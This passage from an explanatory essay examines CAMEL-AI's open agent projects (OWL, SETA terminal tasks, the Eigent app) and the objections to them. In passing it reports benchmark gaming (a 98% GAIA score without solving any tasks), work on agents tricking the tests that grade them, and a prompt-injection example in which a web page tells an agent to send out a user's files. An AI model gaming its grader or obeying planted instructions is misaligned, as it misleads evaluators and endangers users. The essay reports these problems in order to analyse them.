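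Keeping the answers secret does not by itself make a score trustworthy. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at Berkeley scored about 98% on GAIA in April 2026 without solving any of the tasks. GAIA checks only final answers, so finding out how an agent got its score requires a record of its runs. With an open framework, outsiders can produce such records themselves. The OPPO team could do this with OWL, but for Manus it had to rely on the company's figures.

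## Li's open-source programme after OWL, and the objections to it

OWL was open software built around models that other companies had trained. CAMEL-AI's next project was about training itself. CAMEL-AI launched it in spring 2025, during a week of announcements for the community's second birthday, and invited agent builders to join. In the accompanying post, *Scaling Environments for Agents*, it called environments "the missing data for agents".

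### Environments as training data

An environment here is a place where an agent can act, such as a browser or a command line, plus a task and a way to score the result. Language models get most of their knowledge from text, and most text records finished work. A forum answer, for example, gives the command that repaired a server but rarely describes what the earlier, wrong commands did. CAMEL-AI argued that agents trained only on such material struggle with cause and effect in the real world. In an environment, an agent can generate the missing information itself by trying actions and observing the results.

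CAMEL-AI presented this as a move away from prompt engineering, which it considered too rigid for complex or unexpected situations. The first prompting technique it listed was role-based prompts, the method that had made Li's 2023 paper known. It now favoured reinforcement learning, and most of the successes it cited, such as OpenAI's Operator and xAI's Grok 3, were closed systems.

Its brief case for doing the work as a community was that reinforcement learning for agents was too hard to solve without wide collaboration. It pointed to the environments and checking tools that contributors had already built, and asked for proposals. A stronger reason to collaborate is that deciding what counts as success takes knowledge of each field. For example, it may take an accountant rather than a programmer to tell whether an agent has reconciled a set of accounts. But companies can also pay for such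 knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a growing number of start-ups that specialise in building environments.

Others soon began similar open efforts. In October 2025, Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* announced a shared hub for environments, run with Meta. NeurIPS held a *Workshop on Scaling Environments for Agents*, whose abstract also called environments the essential "data" for agents. Fang, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, linked the range of tools an agent can use well to the diversity of the environments it trains in.

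### SETA

The initiative's most substantial result so far is SETA, a project on agents that work in the terminal, the text window where people type commands to a computer. Shen, Rainton and colleagues released 400 training tasks in January 2026 with a blog post called *SETA*. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection to 4,567 in a July paper of the same name. Li is listed last on both, the usual place for a senior researcher. The paper has 22 authors from ten organisations, including the chip company SambaNova, so this part of the community looks more like a research consortium than a group of hobbyists.

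The tasks start from material that people have already checked, such as highly rated answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. One source question was about turning a written date into a calendar object in Java. A first AI agent expanded it into a scenario in which a program that counts events per month crashes when it reads the dates, and may still give wrong counts once the crash is fixed. One possible cause of the wrong counts, explained in a related answer, is that Java's calendar numbers January as 0. A second agent then built the task, with a ready-made computer setup, instructions, a model solution and tests.

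Every task had to pass two automatic checks. If an agent did nothing, all the tests had to fail, and if it ran the reference solution, all of them had to pass. Because the same agent writes the solution and the tests, both can rely on a convention that the instructions never mention, a common fault that these checks miss. Shen and colleagues therefore had another agent review the tasks that no attempt had solved, and it removed 94, about 2% of the total.

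The training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If an attempt passes *k* of *n* tests, its reward is *k/n*, plus 0.2 if it passes them all. For example, if four attempts at a task with eight tests pass 1, 4, 4 and 8 of them, their rewards are 0.125, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2, averaging about 0.58. Training makes the choices in the last attempt more likely because it scored above the average, and makes the choices in the other three less likely. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them. Giving credit for partial success raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%.

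A task that is far too easy or far too hard also produces identical scores. Shen and colleagues used a second process to rewrite tasks according to how well the model did on them, which produced 1,312 of the 4,567 tasks. Among tasks made slightly easier, the median share of tests passed rose from 6% to 38%. Making tasks harder was less reliable, and 60% of the tasks rewritten for that purpose became harder.

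They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its average score over eight runs rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, or from about three tasks to nine or ten. The 12% in the paper's abstract is the best single run. Among other models of the same size, two trained with reinforcement learning had scored 4.9% and 6.7%, and one trained to imitate more than 254,000 records of a stronger model's work had scored 13.0%. The improvement on Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence from a second, much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is weaker. That model's score rose from 40% to 43%, with a reported spread of 2.5 points, so the gain of about three tasks could be chance.

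Neither result shows that more environments make a better agent. Shen and colleagues removed the environments that were too hard for the base model and, to save computing power, trained on only 560 of the 4,567. They did not compare that run with one that used more or fewer environments, so this part of Li's hypothesis remains open.

SETA was more open than OWL had been at its release, because the group published the code, the tasks and the weights of the trained Qwen model. The group called the collection the largest open-source set of its kind, but it may not have held that position for long. In August, *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) listed collections of 14,600 and 37,484 terminal tasks, though their size does not make them open or better. Outsiders have used SETA in ways that support Li's argument for openness. For example, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier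 Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) used 155 SETA tasks to evaluate a method for stopping agents from tricking the tests that grade them.

### Eigent and a new closed rival

Li's company turned the multi-agent software into a product called Eigent, a desktop application in which agents for code, web browsing, documents and media divide a job under a coordinator. According to a software directory, the code became public on 29 July 2025. Li introduced the application on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, under the name lightaime. When a user asked how it differed from Manus, Li answered that Eigent could work with files on the user's computer and run tasks in parallel, while Manus, "as far as I know", could only run them one after another.

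By 2026 the company was positioning Eigent against a different rival, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which reads and edits a user's files and carries out multi-step tasks. Eigent's repository, listed under *The World's First Multi-Agent Workforce*, describes it as a "Local and Free Alternative to Claude Cowork and Codex". In *Eigent vs Claude Cowork*, a comparison on the company's blog, Lai (2026) claims three main advantages for Eigent: users can run everything on their own machines, choose among models from several companies, and inspect or change the code. Lai writes that Cowork allows none of these.

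OWL was promoted largely as an agent people could use without an invitation. Anyone willing to pay can subscribe to Cowork, so Eigent is promoted for the control it offers. Eigent also suits a wider audience than OWL, since an application with windows and buttons is much easier for an office worker to use than OWL's Python scripts were. But OWL was released with a benchmark score, whereas Li said at Eigent's launch that the team had not yet tested it on GAIA. Lai's comparison does not test Eigent and Cowork on the same work.

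Whether data stays local depends on the settings. According to Lai's table, all data stays on the user's machine, but the same page recommends Eigent to people who want to use Claude or Gemini through an online connection. An agent that uses one of those models to answer a question about a contract has to send the model at least part of the contract. Li was more careful on Hacker News, where he wrote that data stays local "unless explicitly shared".

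Lai treats the use of many agents as the most fundamental difference between the products. Yet Eigent now offers a single-agent mode alongside the multi-agent one, according to its documentation. That is sensible for small jobs, where coordination adds overhead, but it fits poorly with CAMEL-AI's claim that general intelligence "must" be a multi-agent system.

### Closed models and commercial interest

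Critics can object that an open agent is still dependent if it relies on a closed model for its reasoning, as OWL did. Li answered this objection on Hacker News, where he told users that they could use their own keys for commercial models or run a local model that could use tools. An open framework at least lets users change model suppliers without replacing all their software.

The value of that choice depends on how good the open models are, and SETA's results are somewhat encouraging. In January, CAMEL's terminal agent scored 46.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.4% with Qwen3-8B. By July it scored 40% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Shen and colleagues could retrain because they had its weights. The test settings may have differed, and Anthropic had stronger models by then, but the gap was far smaller than the one OWL's users had faced. DeepSeek deserves most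 of the credit, since its model scored 40% before any SETA training. Retraining it took 64 high-end Nvidia processors, which few volunteers have.

Shen and colleagues generated all of SETA's tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. People can use the finished tasks without Claude, but anyone who wants to make thousands more in the same way needs a model that can write them.

The commercial objection has also become stronger since OWL. On its careers page, Li's company, Eigent AI, calls CAMEL-AI its "flagship project". According to Eigent's *Pricing*, people can use the application free with their own keys or local models, or pay $19.90 or $99.99 a month for plans that include credits for Eigent's cloud service. These credits are worth $20 and $100 at the company's rate of 100 credits to the dollar, so subscribers are mostly buying computing. Large customers can also order custom training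 environments, datasets and checking tools, the same kind of thing that Li's community asks volunteers to build.

Eigent comes closest to answering the objection with its pledge to give 10% of every subscription back to the open-source community. It describes the pledge as building on CAMEL-AI's research, so some of the money may go to the group Li leads. A better reply is that Eigent's competitors can also build on CAMEL, and that open code makes many of Li's claims easier to check.

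This reply is weaker for Eigent itself. Lai says the application is fully open source under Apache 2.0, the licence CAMEL uses. SourcePulse, a site that summarises code projects, says Eigent's licence is based on Apache 2.0 "with additional conditions". On its support page, Eigent describes free self-hosting as meant for individuals, small teams or non-commercial projects, and offers brand customisation in a separate plan. Apache 2.0 does not limit commercial use. The licence may have changed, so a business should read the current text before relying on Lai's description.

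Eigent's reception is also hard to judge from its launch. One Hacker News user asked why almost every positive comment came from an account with one point of karma, the forum's reputation score. A score that low usually means the account is new or little used. It does not show who wrote the comments, but it makes them poor evidence of independent enthusiasm.

### Security

A flaw in an agent framework can do more damage than one in a chatbot because agents run commands and open files. Many open projects also depend on volunteers who have little time for security. CAMEL-AI acknowledged this problem in *Securing the Open Source Supply Chain* and described its work under GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which gives projects money and three weeks of training and expert help. CAMEL-AI was one of 71 projects in the fund's first two rounds.

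CAMEL-AI began scanning every proposed code change for known kinds of vulnerability and set up alerts for passwords or keys that contributors publish by accident. It reviewed the outside software that CAMEL relies on, wrote a plan for responding to incidents, and published its first instructions for reporting security problems. The scans soon found a few faults, which the team fixed. CAMEL-AI also strengthened its controls so that a person has the final say over an agent's potentially risky actions.

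These are ordinary good practices, and a project that many developers build on should have them. But most of them protect the code, and agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which code scans do not find. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a web page that an agent is summarising might contain instructions to send the user's files to a stranger. CAMEL-AI called prompt injection "the big one" on its list of future work and said it was still researching how to stop it. Human approval helps only if the software flags the action as risky and the person reads the request before agreeing.

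Closed agents have this weakness too, since their models also read untrusted text. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents running on the open-source framework OpenClaw in February 2026, classified eight of its sixteen cases as harmful. It showed that agents with real access can fail in serious ways, but did not test whether open frameworks are worse. Defenders and attackers can both read open-source code. Whether that improves security on balance depends on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws people find. The fund's training was meant to speed up those fixes.

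### Misuse

Li seems to have discussed misuse well before OWL. In *We are Building A HuggingFace-like Community for Multi-agent systems*, CAMEL-AI quotes The Economist as saying that Li "highlights the potential of multi-agent systems to bypass traditional AI limitations". The examples given are phishing emails and "cyber bug development". CAMEL-AI listed this among its "success stories", though it was probably a warning. The likely source is *Today’s AI models are impressive. Teams of them will be formidable*, an Economist article from May 2024. According to its subtitle, teamwork will make models more capable "for good and ill". The quoted sentence is the newspaper's summary, not Li's own words, and doesn't include his view of what developers should do.

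Li co-signed a more direct statement in the SETA paper. Shen and colleagues acknowledged that better terminal agents could help people break into systems or automate attacks. They said they had partly reduced the risk by using public, non-sensitive sources and building the tasks in sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent cannot harm other systems. A sandbox protects the researchers' machines during training but offers no protection once someone downloads the model and runs it elsewhere. The skills an agent needs to administer a server are also useful for attacking one.

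CAMEL's maintainers give a broader reason for working in the open. They say that studying agents on a large scale can reveal their "potential risks". The small model that SETA released gives attackers little they don't already have, because it still fails about nine in ten benchmark tasks and much stronger models are easy to get. But a company that runs a closed agent can suspend a user who abuses it, while CAMEL-AI cannot take back code or weights that people have already copied. The risk of misuse becomes harder to dismiss as open models improve, though the same progress makes Li's agents less dependent on closed companies.
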